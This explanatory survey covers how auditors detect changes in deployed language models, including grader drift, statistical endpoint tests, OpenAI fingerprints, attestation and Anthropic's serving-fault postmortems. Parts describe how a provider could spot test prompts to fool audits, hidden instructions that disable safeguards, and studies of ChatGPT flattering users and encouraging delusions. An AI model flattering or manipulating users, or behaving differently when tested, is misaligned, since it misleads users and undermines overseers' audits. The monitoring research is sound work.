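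Real interactions can be much larger. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had a Gemini model score about 1,500 chatbot answers and 1,500 summaries, then score them again with a stricter grading prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the chatbot answers' average helpfulness score fell by 0.15 and their verbosity score rose slightly, while the summaries' average score for overall quality fell by 0.23. A correction calculated from one kind of text can therefore be wrong for another, which matters when a new version of a system writes noticeably differently.

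If the old grader is no longer available, the auditor cannot get its score of 76 for the new outputs. The other three scores still show that the new grader is 6 points stricter on the old outputs and that the system has fallen by 3 points according to the new grader. The auditor can only estimate the missing score by adding 6 points to 71, and the result, 77, is right only if there is no interaction. A regulator who had required a score of at least 75 under the old grader would have the same difficulty converting that minimum, which becomes 69 if the new grader is 6 points stricter and 70 if it is 5 points stricter.

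If the auditor has also thrown away the old outputs, only the 80 and the 71 remain, and no analysis can divide the 9 points between the system and the grader. Auditors should therefore keep every output and, if they know a grader is about to close, have both graders score the same new outputs before it does. Those who rely on Perspective have until the end of December to do this. The old grader should also rescore the old outputs on the second date, because even a judge with a fixed version changes some verdicts when it runs again.

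Human graders can't return to the standards they had a year earlier, so the auditor can mix old and new outputs in random order, remove the dates, and have the same people grade everything within a few days. This measures how much the outputs have changed by the graders' current standards. Comparing their new grades for the old outputs with the original grades shows how much the grading has changed.

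Companies that monitor a system continuously can keep rescoring a fixed set of outputs with permanent human labels, which Li calls anchors. A change in the system can't affect the anchors, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. Li's method was tested in 60 simulated runs on chatbot answers in which only the judge had become stricter. With 200 anchors and one rescored at every fifth item, it never attributed the change to the system. With 50 anchors and one rescored at every twentieth item, it did so in 48 of the 60 runs, because the stricter scores triggered an alarm about the system before enough anchors had been rescored to detect the change in the judge. Continuous monitoring also needs a formal test designed for constant checking, since an ordinary test repeated at every anchor raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

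### How much an unchanged model seems to change

Regrading old outputs doesn't show whether they differ from new ones by more than chance would produce. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measures the chance difference with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests whether a model seeks more money, access or influence than its task requires. Kaplan had 40 versions and configurations of two small open-weight models answer the full set twice. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. An auditor who found a 3-point change on these questions between two dates would have no reason to think that the model had changed.

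The null test also helps interpret a finding of no change. Kaplan calculates the smallest change that a comparison would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times its standard error. When one of the models reasoned before answering, its answers varied little and a change of about 3 points was detectable. Without reasoning, and for the other model, the smallest detectable change was between 6.5 and 11 points. On a separate test of 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points, so a model could start to comply with another 10% of them without the auditor noticing.

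The grader, another open-weight language model, contributed only 2 to 16% of the variability in these comparisons, and it gave 98.5% of 600 replies the same label on a second grading. These figures would not reveal a grader that was consistently too strict or too lenient, but Kaplan argues that such bias cancels if the same grader assesses the outputs from before and after a change, unless it can't recognise the change at all. This is true of a constant offset, but an interaction between grader and system version doesn't cancel, which is why the two graders in the example disagreed about whether the system had fallen by 4 points or 3. Auditors can also keep a copy of an open-weight grader, so no company can withdraw it.

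Kaplan then trained the models on medical advice, varying the share of it that was harmful. When one model reasoned before answering, training on a mixture that was 75% harmful had no detectable effect on its answers about its own interests. With reasoning switched off, its rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower than that of a version trained only on good advice. An audit repeated with reasoning on would have missed this change. Before any harmful training, about 95% of the model's answers were acceptable with reasoning and 85% without it. If a provider switched reasoning off by default between two audits, the auditor could therefore mistake the drop for a change in the model itself.

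Kaplan induced all these changes deliberately, so they don't show how often providers' updates have similar effects. Readings of the original model also varied by up to about 3 points from one server to another. Two audits on different dates will usually run on different equipment, and Kaplan advises against treating differences of that size as drift.

### A moving name and a fixed snapshot

Auditors of commercial systems can usually test only an endpoint. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusions and conspiracy theories. A language model, Kimi K2, played a troubled user in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for behaviour such as flattering the user, encouraging a delusion or suggesting outside help. Kirgis and colleagues report that the same ChatGPT-5 endpoint completely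 reversed its behaviour when they tested it again two months later.

The endpoint name "gpt-5-chat-latest" is a pointer, so OpenAI could have moved it to a different model between the tests. This is the most likely explanation for such a large change, but the simulated user could also have behaved differently. Kimi K2 chose each message in response to the previous reply, so the conversations could diverge after the first turn even if ChatGPT was unchanged. Resending the saved user messages, with the original replies as the conversation history, would show how the new version responds in the same situation. Sampling several replies to each message would also show how much of the difference is due to chance.

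The grading probably matters less here. The two assistants' overall scores correlated only moderately (0.52), but the main findings were the same whichever grader the researchers used. To rule out a change in standards, the assistants could regrade some of the earlier conversations alongside the later ones.

Auditors also need to access the model the same way each time. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-4o through its API, the interface for software developers, for testing how ChatGPT's website behaves, but that version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as the website did. An auditor who tested the website in spring and the API in summer could easily mistake this difference for a change over time.

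*Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (Pereira and Garcia, 2026) compared short and detailed descriptions of software quality in prompts for writing code, using a fixed snapshot of GPT-5.4. Pereira and Garcia collected the results for short descriptions in April and May and those for detailed descriptions in June, so any drift in the model would have looked like an effect of the descriptions. To check for drift, they repeated one of the earlier tests in August on all 164 programming tasks at temperature zero. The model solved 92% of the tasks, down from 93% the first time. One task went from failing to passing and three from passing to failing. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 1.

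This is good evidence against a large decline in simple programming, because automated tests graded the code on both dates. It doesn't show whether the model had become more or less willing to answer dangerous questions. The comparison is also between spring and August, while the original concern was about June. If two runs on the same day would also have differed on about four tasks, the snapshot may not have changed.

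An earlier check in June was biased toward showing improvement because Pereira and Garcia had deliberately included many tasks that the model had failed in the spring. The success rate on the 30 tasks they repeated rose from 63% to 77%, which had seemed to show drift. The 63% means 11 failures, the same number as in the whole set of 164 tasks. A task that the model failed through bad luck can only stay the same or improve on a second attempt, so a sample with many failures will tend to improve even if the model is unchanged. The August check avoided this bias by repeating every task. Auditors who want a smaller sample should choose it without looking at the earlier results.

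### A judge that appeared to collapse

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) attributes a much larger change to a hidden update. In the experiment, an AI agent chose at random among 11 answering strategies, such as working step by step or using analogies. A GPT-4o snapshot compared each answer with one produced by a standard method. The agent then became more likely to reuse a strategy that won and less likely to reuse one that lost.

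Liu measured whether training the agent on one kind of task affected the weights it later learned on another. The coupling coefficient is zero if the earlier training made no difference. In eight runs in May 2026, the coefficient for training on text tasks before visual ones averaged 1.18 and was never below 0.73. In eight runs in June, it was exactly zero every time. The snapshot's name and the intermediary service that relayed the requests were the same in both months, so Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation.

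The difference between the two sets of runs is far too large to be due to chance, but its size doesn't identify the cause. All eight runs in one month used the same intermediary service during the same period, so a fault in that service could have affected all of them. The agent's answers came from another hosted model, DeepSeek-chat, which could also have changed.

The exact zeros are suspicious. The agent chose strategies at random, so the weights should have differed slightly after different training, even if the judge had no preferences. Identical weights would be easier to explain if the program had recorded no verdicts, for example because the service returned errors, and so had never updated the weights. In a separate test with GPT-4o, Liu found equal weights and an accuracy of zero, and excluded the result as a data artefact.

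Runs with other judges also tended to give either zero or a large value. With Alibaba's qwen-plus, about 25 of 30 runs gave zero, and the average over all 30 implies that the rest averaged about 1.1. An update to GPT-4o can't explain those zeros. They could come from a fault in the experiment that affected only some runs, although Liu's results don't prove this.

The strongest evidence against a lasting update comes from Liu's repetition on 27 June. Liu requested the same snapshot name through a different intermediary service and again found strong effects in all five runs, averaging 1.25. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot for everyone, the change should have appeared through the second service too. OpenAI could have reversed an update before that date, or the two services could have sent requests to different models. But a problem with the first service would explain the same results without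 any change by OpenAI. Liu calls a test through the second service a replication on the official API, but says elsewhere in the paper that no official replication took place.

Liu did not save the agent's final weights from May. Saved pairs of answers would have been even more useful than the weights, because Liu could have sent the same pairs to GPT-4o through both services and compared the verdicts. If the judge's original replies from the June runs still exist, reading a few would show whether GPT-4o returned any verdicts.

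## Statistical tests of whether an endpoint has changed

Repeating a full audit every week would be expensive, and the graders' standards could drift between rounds. Researchers have therefore developed cheaper tests that need no grader. An auditor collects outputs from an endpoint and tests whether they could have come from the same source as a set of reference outputs.

### Comparing two samples

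Statisticians call this a two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that both sets of outputs come from the same distribution, meaning that every possible output has the same probability in both. The auditor measures how different the two sets are and calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. If the p-value is below a chosen limit, usually 5%, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. With a 5% limit, an unchanged endpoint causes a false alarm in 5% of tests. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference.

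*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the simplest versions. The auditor asks an endpoint to pick a letter, number or colour from a list, because models have strong preferences, which vary from one to another. Suppose the endpoint picks blue 60 times in 100 in March and 45 times in 100 in June. If nothing had changed, we would expect about 52.5 blue answers and 47.5 others each month. Each of the four counts differs from its expected value by 7.5. Squaring each difference, dividing it by the expected value and adding the results gives a chi-squared statistic of 4.5 and a p-value of about 0.03, so the auditor would reject the null hypothesis.

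The full method uses five such questions, each asked 50 times, and combines the five p-values so that the smallest counts most. For the four models in the cost analysis, it was correct more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

The choice of reference determines what the test can show. If the reference outputs came from the same endpoint in March, the test shows whether the endpoint has changed since then. If they came from published weights run on the auditor's own computers, it shows whether the endpoint behaves like the published model. Miao and colleagues mostly use the developer's official endpoint as the reference for checking relays, which are companies that resell access to others' models. The researchers store and reuse the official answers, so a later update to the official endpoint could make an honest relay look dishonest.

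### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced this way of framing the problem for language models. Free text is harder to compare than colours because a model seldom writes the same long answer twice. They therefore measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between two sets of answers is:

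distance = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets have the same source, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, and the distance is close to zero. The auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original distance. Several of the later methods also use this procedure, called a permutation test.

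In simulations, the researchers asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages, ten times each. The test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarking and several levels of quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save money). They then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of the endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published.

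The test can detect a change even when the prompts are unrelated to it. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code, the test also detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia text. An auditor can therefore use harmless prompts to check for a new version of a model.

### Comparing one answer with a hundred

Sending the same prompt ten times looks unusual, so a dishonest provider could recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the endpoint only once and use ordinary questions from real users. The auditor needs the model's weights and proceeds as follows:

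1. Send a prompt once to the endpoint and 100 times to a local copy of the model.
2. Score every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its tokens come, on average. The score uses the logarithm of each token's rank.
3. Find where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local scores, as a percentile.
4. Repeat this for 100 prompts and test whether the percentiles are spread evenly.

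If the endpoint runs the same model in the same way, its answers are as likely to fall in the top tenth as in any other tenth. Percentiles that bunch together indicate a difference.

The rank-based test was better than Gao and colleagues' test at detecting hidden instructions that disable a model's safeguards. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantisation in two of the three models tested. On one commercial endpoint, Gao and colleagues' test rejected the null hypothesis every time, while the rank-based test rejected it only 19% of the time. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, Gao and colleagues' test rejected the null hypothesis only 21% of the time.

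### Reading the probabilities

Some providers return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the letter "x" and request one token in reply. They average each token's log probability over repeated requests, because batching and hardware differences make the values fluctuate. They compare the averages from two periods with a permutation test.

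The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. But only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the log probabilities that the method needs.

They monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

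Some of the same researchers later achieved similar sensitivity using text alone. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. Even at temperature zero, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other on these prompts. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

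The auditor finds these prompts by sending many short random ones three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. In the field study, the researchers recorded up to five such prompts for each of 53 endpoints and checked them daily with three requests per prompt. They found eight lasting changes in 23 days. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. The usual version of this method requires a temperature at or near zero, which several of the newest models don't allow.

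### Stability Monitor

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which also uses text alone but asks every endpoint the same questions. It sends 800 short requests and converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. It compares the new embeddings with a stored baseline, using the average distance between the two sets minus the average distances within them. It declares a change based on the evidence accumulated over successive comparisons, then uses the newest answers as the baseline.

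The researchers tested the system by secretly changing a model on their own server. At the next check, the system detected switches to a different model, a newer version, different serving software and quantisation. It took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

They also monitored several providers of the model Kimi K2 in November 2025. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable, while almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. In December, the provider Parasail confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed.

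### Honest endpoints also vary

Two honest providers can run the same model differently. Each chooses a temperature, the precision of the weights, penalties for repeating words and perhaps a default system prompt, and usually doesn't document these choices. A test that accepts only one reference configuration may therefore reject an honest endpoint. Collecting more data makes this more likely, because the test becomes sensitive to smaller differences. *Testing for LLM response differences* (Acharyya, Priebe and Helm, 2025) found that even adding dots to a name in a question significantly changed a model's answers, and that with enough answers a standard test rejected the null hypothesis.

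One solution is a composite null hypothesis, which covers every configuration the auditor considers legitimate. The auditor flags an endpoint only if its outputs fit none of them. Gao and colleagues accepted two levels of numerical precision and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, accept 16 to 19 configurations. They look for providers who answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model. The auditor needs only text from the endpoint but must have the weights of the model it claims to serve:

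1. Collect one answer to each of 200 prompts.
2. Use the weights to calculate how surprising each answer is. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the answer's score z is (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation.
3. Find the temperature at which the scores average closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings, which tend to shift all the answers together.
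4. Count the answers that still have a score above 3.
5. Flag the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold that each legitimate configuration would exceed at most 5% of the time. The threshold was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

The main study used 143,955 responses. On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When another model answered 10% of the requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. With long answers and default settings, the test almost never detected this substitute, even when the older release answered a quarter of the requests.

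A test that accepts too few configurations can flag a legitimate endpoint. When Mei and colleagues removed the repetition penalties from their list, the test flagged the developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. But accepting more configurations also makes real changes harder to detect. With the full list, adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test had no power to detect 10% substitution by the closest model in the main comparison.

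A customer checking for cheap substitutes and a safety auditor should therefore accept different configurations as unchanged. A change of temperature may not matter to the customer, and API-TAIL is designed to filter out most of its effect. It does matter to the auditor, because a higher temperature can make a model refuse harmful requests less consistently. The auditor should treat only the audited configuration, including its temperature and system prompt, as unchanged, while allowing for normal variation in hardware and batching.

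| Test | Needed from the endpoint | Needed for comparison | Requests per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Text from the weights or from an earlier date | 250 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text | Model weights | 100 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | Earlier log probabilities | 10 in experiments, 24 in the field |
| Tied-token prompts | Text at very low temperature | Earlier text | 15 |
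| Stability Monitor | Text | Earlier text | 800 |
| Multiple-choice questions (Miao and colleagues) | Text | Text from a trusted endpoint | 250 |
| API-TAIL | Text | Model weights | 200 |

Outside auditors don't have the weights of proprietary models such as Claude or GPT-6, so they have to test for changes by comparing text outputs unless the provider returns log probabilities or allows very low temperatures.

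### Testing every day

A false-alarm rate of 5% is acceptable for a single test but too high for continuous monitoring. If an auditor runs 30 independent daily tests on an unchanged endpoint, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Hourly tests of 189 unchanged endpoints would produce about 227 false alarms a day. Chauvin and colleagues avoided this in their log-probability study by reporting a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. A rule this strict will miss many small changes.

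Daily tests against the same stored reference aren't fully independent. If the reference sample is unusual by chance, the same false alarm can return every day, and repeating the test won't expose the mistake. A large reference sample reduces this risk. Miao and colleagues collect 1,000 reference answers to each question but only 50 per question in each audit.

An auditor who knows the number of tests in advance can divide the 5% false positive rate among them. For 30 tests, each p-value must be below 0.17%. Sequential tests don't require a fixed number. The auditor updates a running score of the evidence and can check it as often as needed.

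Suppose 5% of a system's outputs were unsafe when an auditor approved it, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 10%. The auditor keeps a score that starts at 1. Each unsafe output multiplies it by 2, which is 10% divided by 5%, and each safe output multiplies it by 0.947, which is 90% divided by 95%. If the rate is still 5%, these multipliers average exactly 1, so the expected score stays at 1. The probability that the score reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however long the monitoring continues. If the rate has risen to 10%, the score typically reaches 20 after about 145 outputs.

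*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proposes a more general version, which averages the scores for many possible higher failure rates and withdraws a system's approval when the average crosses the limit. The outcomes don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of failure never exceeds the reference rate. An auditor should therefore set that rate somewhat above the best estimate. Unlike the tests of text or probabilities, this method monitors the audited property directly. However, it needs a grader, and a stricter grader could also trigger the alarm.

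Stability Monitor uses the same kind of running evidence to compare text. When Li monitored a judge this way, the sequential test raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged runs, far fewer than the ordinary repeated test. The ordinary test seemed faster partly because some of its alarms came before the change happened. But waiting for stronger evidence delays some real alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this balance between false alarms and delay as the central problem in monitoring language models.

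### A different distribution and a different audit result

An alarm shows that the outputs have changed, but the change may not affect what the auditor measured. The missing space at the start of each answer is one example. In another, Chauvin and colleagues found an endpoint whose returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

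Even a large distance between two sets of outputs may have little to do with performance. Gao and colleagues found that, across pairs of endpoints, their distance measure explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming problems. Some pairs were far apart even though both endpoints failed nearly every problem, for example when one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

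These tests can also miss an important safety change. If a provider removed a filter that blocked questions about weapons, the model would still give the same replies to "x" and pick the same colours. A filter may affect answers on only one subject, whereas fine-tuning usually affects answers on many.

The auditor can make the test more relevant by comparing grades instead of words. Gao and colleagues point out that their method also works if it considers only whether each answer passes a check. It then responds only to differences in the pass rate. This requires more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe outputs from 5% to 10%, an auditor needs about 435 independent outputs from each date, all graded to the same standard. Chauvin and colleagues suggest running the cheap test often and investigating more thoroughly when it raises an alarm. The auditor should still repeat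 the safety audit occasionally when there is no alarm, because changes such as the removed filter may not trigger one.

Passing a test also doesn't prove that the model is the same. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used Model Equality Testing on unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models. They warn that a pass doesn't certify honest service because the test covers only the sampled outputs. A test may also miss a real difference in those outputs. With short answers, API-TAIL had a power of only 0.33 against 10% substitution by one copy of the previous release, so about two-thirds of such audits would pass the endpoint.

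A provider who knows the test prompts can answer them with the old model and everything else with the new one. Auditors can make this harder by keeping some prompts secret, changing them regularly and sending them from ordinary accounts. If the test detects a change on the secret prompts but not on the public ones, the provider may have adapted to the test.

### OpenAI's system fingerprint

OpenAI attaches a code called the system fingerprint to replies from one of its older interfaces. According to its documentation, the code identifies the configuration that served the request, so an auditor might hope to detect changes by reading it. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt from the same account to six model names, in batches of 100, at temperature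 zero and with a fixed seed.

| Model name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Each dated snapshot had fewer fingerprints than the undated name of the same model, but every snapshot's fingerprint changed over time. An auditor who treated each new fingerprint as a new system would have to restart the audit almost constantly. The fingerprints did help identify which snapshot an undated name pointed to. The name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two, which is consistent with OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI now lists the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its newer interface doesn't return it.

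These changes are in metadata. Ristea and Mavroudis counted the codes but didn't test whether outputs with different codes differed. A new code could mean a new safety filter, or only that another group of servers had answered. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the serving configuration changes continuously, which may be true, but the data don't show how many of the changes affect outputs. Their claim that this variation would defeat some behavioural tests therefore needs evidence from outputs.

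The log-probability study by Chauvin and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that most of the changes matter. It found no change in the August 2024 snapshot between June and December 2025. Its rule for detecting a change was strict and it covered an earlier period, so it doesn't rule out small changes in spring 2026. A two-sample test on the outputs, grouped by fingerprint, would answer the question more directly.

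### How long an audit stays valid

Ristea and Mavroudis argue that a published audit finding may no longer apply once the provider changes the system. For example, an auditor finds that a system is safe and publishes the result under the model's name, and the provider then changes a filter or a system prompt but keeps the name. The finding may still be true of the system the auditor tested, but nobody can tell from the name whether it applies to the one now in service. Ristea and Mavroudis call such a claim "unbound".

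The same problem affects audits before release, because the public may not receive exactly the system the auditor examined. It also affects regulators. Authorities in several jurisdictions took action after reports in late 2025 that xAI's chatbot Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, but according to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version replaced it.

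They read the EU's AI Act as assuming that an audit remains informative until the provider declares a change, and California's SB-53, a law on the most advanced models, as requiring developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". Both approaches depend on someone recognising a relevant change and reporting it. They argue that without an independent check, a regulator must either repeat audits on a fixed schedule or accept that any user may be dealing with an untested system.

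The argument depends on which changes count. Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable if it leads to "materially different" configurations, and they include hardware and serving software in the configuration. A service that runs on two kinds of GPU might therefore fail a strict version of this test from the start. A more useful standard would treat a change as material if it could alter the audit's conclusion about the property being tested. A new GPU might then matter for a test of exact reproducibility but not for a test of dangerous advice.

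Monitoring studies suggest roughly how quickly audits might go out of date. The log-probability study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random and at the same rate everywhere, about 65% of endpoints would go six months without one. The study of tied-token prompts found eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. Under the same assumptions, only about 30% would go six months without a change. The second study covered mostly inexpensive endpoints and used a different rule for identifying changes. Neither rate applies to every provider, and neither study determined how many changes would have altered an audit's conclusion. An auditor could therefore make an approval conditional on continued monitoring instead of giving it a fixed expiry date.

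### Cryptographic attestation

A provider could also prove what it is running. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a form of attestation in which the provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even its operator can't easily alter. When the system starts, the hardware records a cryptographic summary of the weights and serving configuration. It then signs each output with a key tied to that record. An auditor can check the signature without seeing the weights, and any change to the weights or configuration produces a different record.

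Attestation can reveal a change that a provider has hidden from behavioural tests. But the provider has to cooperate, install suitable hardware, adapt its software and manage the signing keys. Ristea and Mavroudis say the infrastructure for this doesn't yet exist at commercial scale. Attestation also fails if the provider controls the whole system that issues the records.

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of protected hardware. They let a provider prove which model produced an output without revealing the model itself. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. Chauvin and colleagues cite a newer one that takes several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is still far too slow for a busy service. Another method, TOPLOC, needs much less computation because it records a compact summary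 of the model's calculations, but it also requires the provider's cooperation.

A single record of the whole configuration would have much the same weakness as OpenAI's fingerprint, because routine maintenance would change it. Separate records for the weights, system prompt, safety filters and hardware would let an auditor ignore a new server and investigate a new filter. The auditor would still have to test whether the new filter made the system less safe.

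## Providers' own reports of hidden faults and changes

External tests can show that an endpoint has changed but seldom show why. When the provider later publishes the cause, auditors can check what outsiders had inferred and work out which audit designs would have caught the problem.

In April 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model file never changed, that every server ran the same software and that the company saw no way for drift to happen. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, kept a copy of the reply. Clinton may have been right about Claude 3, but in September 2025 Anthropic reported that three faults in its serving systems had made Claude's answers worse.

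### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers August and early September of that year. The first fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version with a much longer input limit. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

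The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some of its TPUs (AI chips designed by Google). The software then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. As a result, a few people who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips. Anthropic's software discards the least likely tokens before drawing one. Because the model runs across many chips, the software has to compare probabilities from all of them, and it used a fast approximate method to find the highest. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes went missing at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. They removed it in late August 2025 because they thought a rewrite had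 fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding the compiler fault, which made the approximate method return completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations.

Anthropic found that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and that the fault appeared or disappeared depending on details such as whether debugging tools were running. An auditor who sent each prompt ten times that week would have counted the failures as output variance. In a sense the failures were variance, but a faulty serving configuration caused them, and repairing it would have removed them.

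### Why the company's evaluations missed them

Anthropic admits that its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can still end correctly after a bad token in the middle. The faults also had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. More broadly, Anthropic says it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

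Random variation makes a fault harder to detect when it affects few requests. Suppose the faulty servers cut the pass rate on some test from 80% to 60% (Anthropic has published no figure for the real effect). If they handle 0.8% of requests, the average falls only to 79.84%. An evaluator would need about a million independent outputs each from before and after the fault to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If they handle 16% of requests, the average falls to 0.84 × 80 + 0.16 × 60, or 76.8%, and about 2,600 outputs from each period would be enough.

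Even those numbers hold only if the evaluator's requests pass through the same routing as everyone else's. Engineers who test a model on their own servers will miss a routing fault no matter how large their sample is. Anthropic has said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public, which addresses this problem.

A unit test, a simpler check that runs one small piece of software and compares the result with a known answer, might have caught the compiler fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests. For the method that finds the most likely tokens, the right answer is always known and there is no sampling noise. But the test would have had to use one of the batch sizes that triggered the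 fault, so it might not have worked.

### One account sees 80 and another sees 60

Sticky routing can also make two auditors disagree. In an extreme hypothetical case, the provider fixes routing by account, so that 16% of accounts always reach the faulty servers and the rest never do. With the same pass rates, the average over all traffic is still 76.8%, but an auditor with a single account will measure either about 80% or about 60%, depending on the account. If two auditors each have one account, chosen independently, there is a 27% chance that they reach different kinds of server.

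To a regulator, this would look like a disagreement between auditors, and the usual remedies wouldn't settle it. If the auditors exchange transcripts, they will find that their graders agree but the outputs differ. The auditor who saw 60% can send all the prompts again, get about 60% again and rule out chance. If the two audits took place in different weeks, it would be natural but wrong to conclude that the system changed in between.

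Auditors can expose the cause by sending the same prompts from several accounts on the same day and having one grader score all the outputs together, without knowing which account each came from. With 200 outputs per account, a difference of 20 points is about 4.5 times its standard error, so the accounts would separate clearly into two groups. Getting enough accounts is harder. With ten, there is an 83% chance that at least one reaches the faulty servers, and a 95% chance requires 18. If only 0.8% of accounts were affected, a 95% chance would require more than 370.

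In the variance calculations, the account acts like a grader offset, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points in this example. Spreading the same prompts over ten accounts reduces the standard deviation to 2.3 points.

Anthropic's actual routing was less rigid than this, since it tied follow-up requests to a server but did not assign accounts permanently. The effect on an audit with long conversations would still have been similar. If the first request is misrouted and all 20 replies then come from the faulty server, the auditor has one piece of evidence about the routing, not 20. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so an auditor who reached Sonnet 4 through Google would have been very unlikely to encounter the fault.

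### Changes around an unchanged model in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced about six weeks of complaints to three product changes in the software between the user and the model. The company found that the API was unaffected, so an auditor who tested the same models directly through it would have seen nothing wrong.

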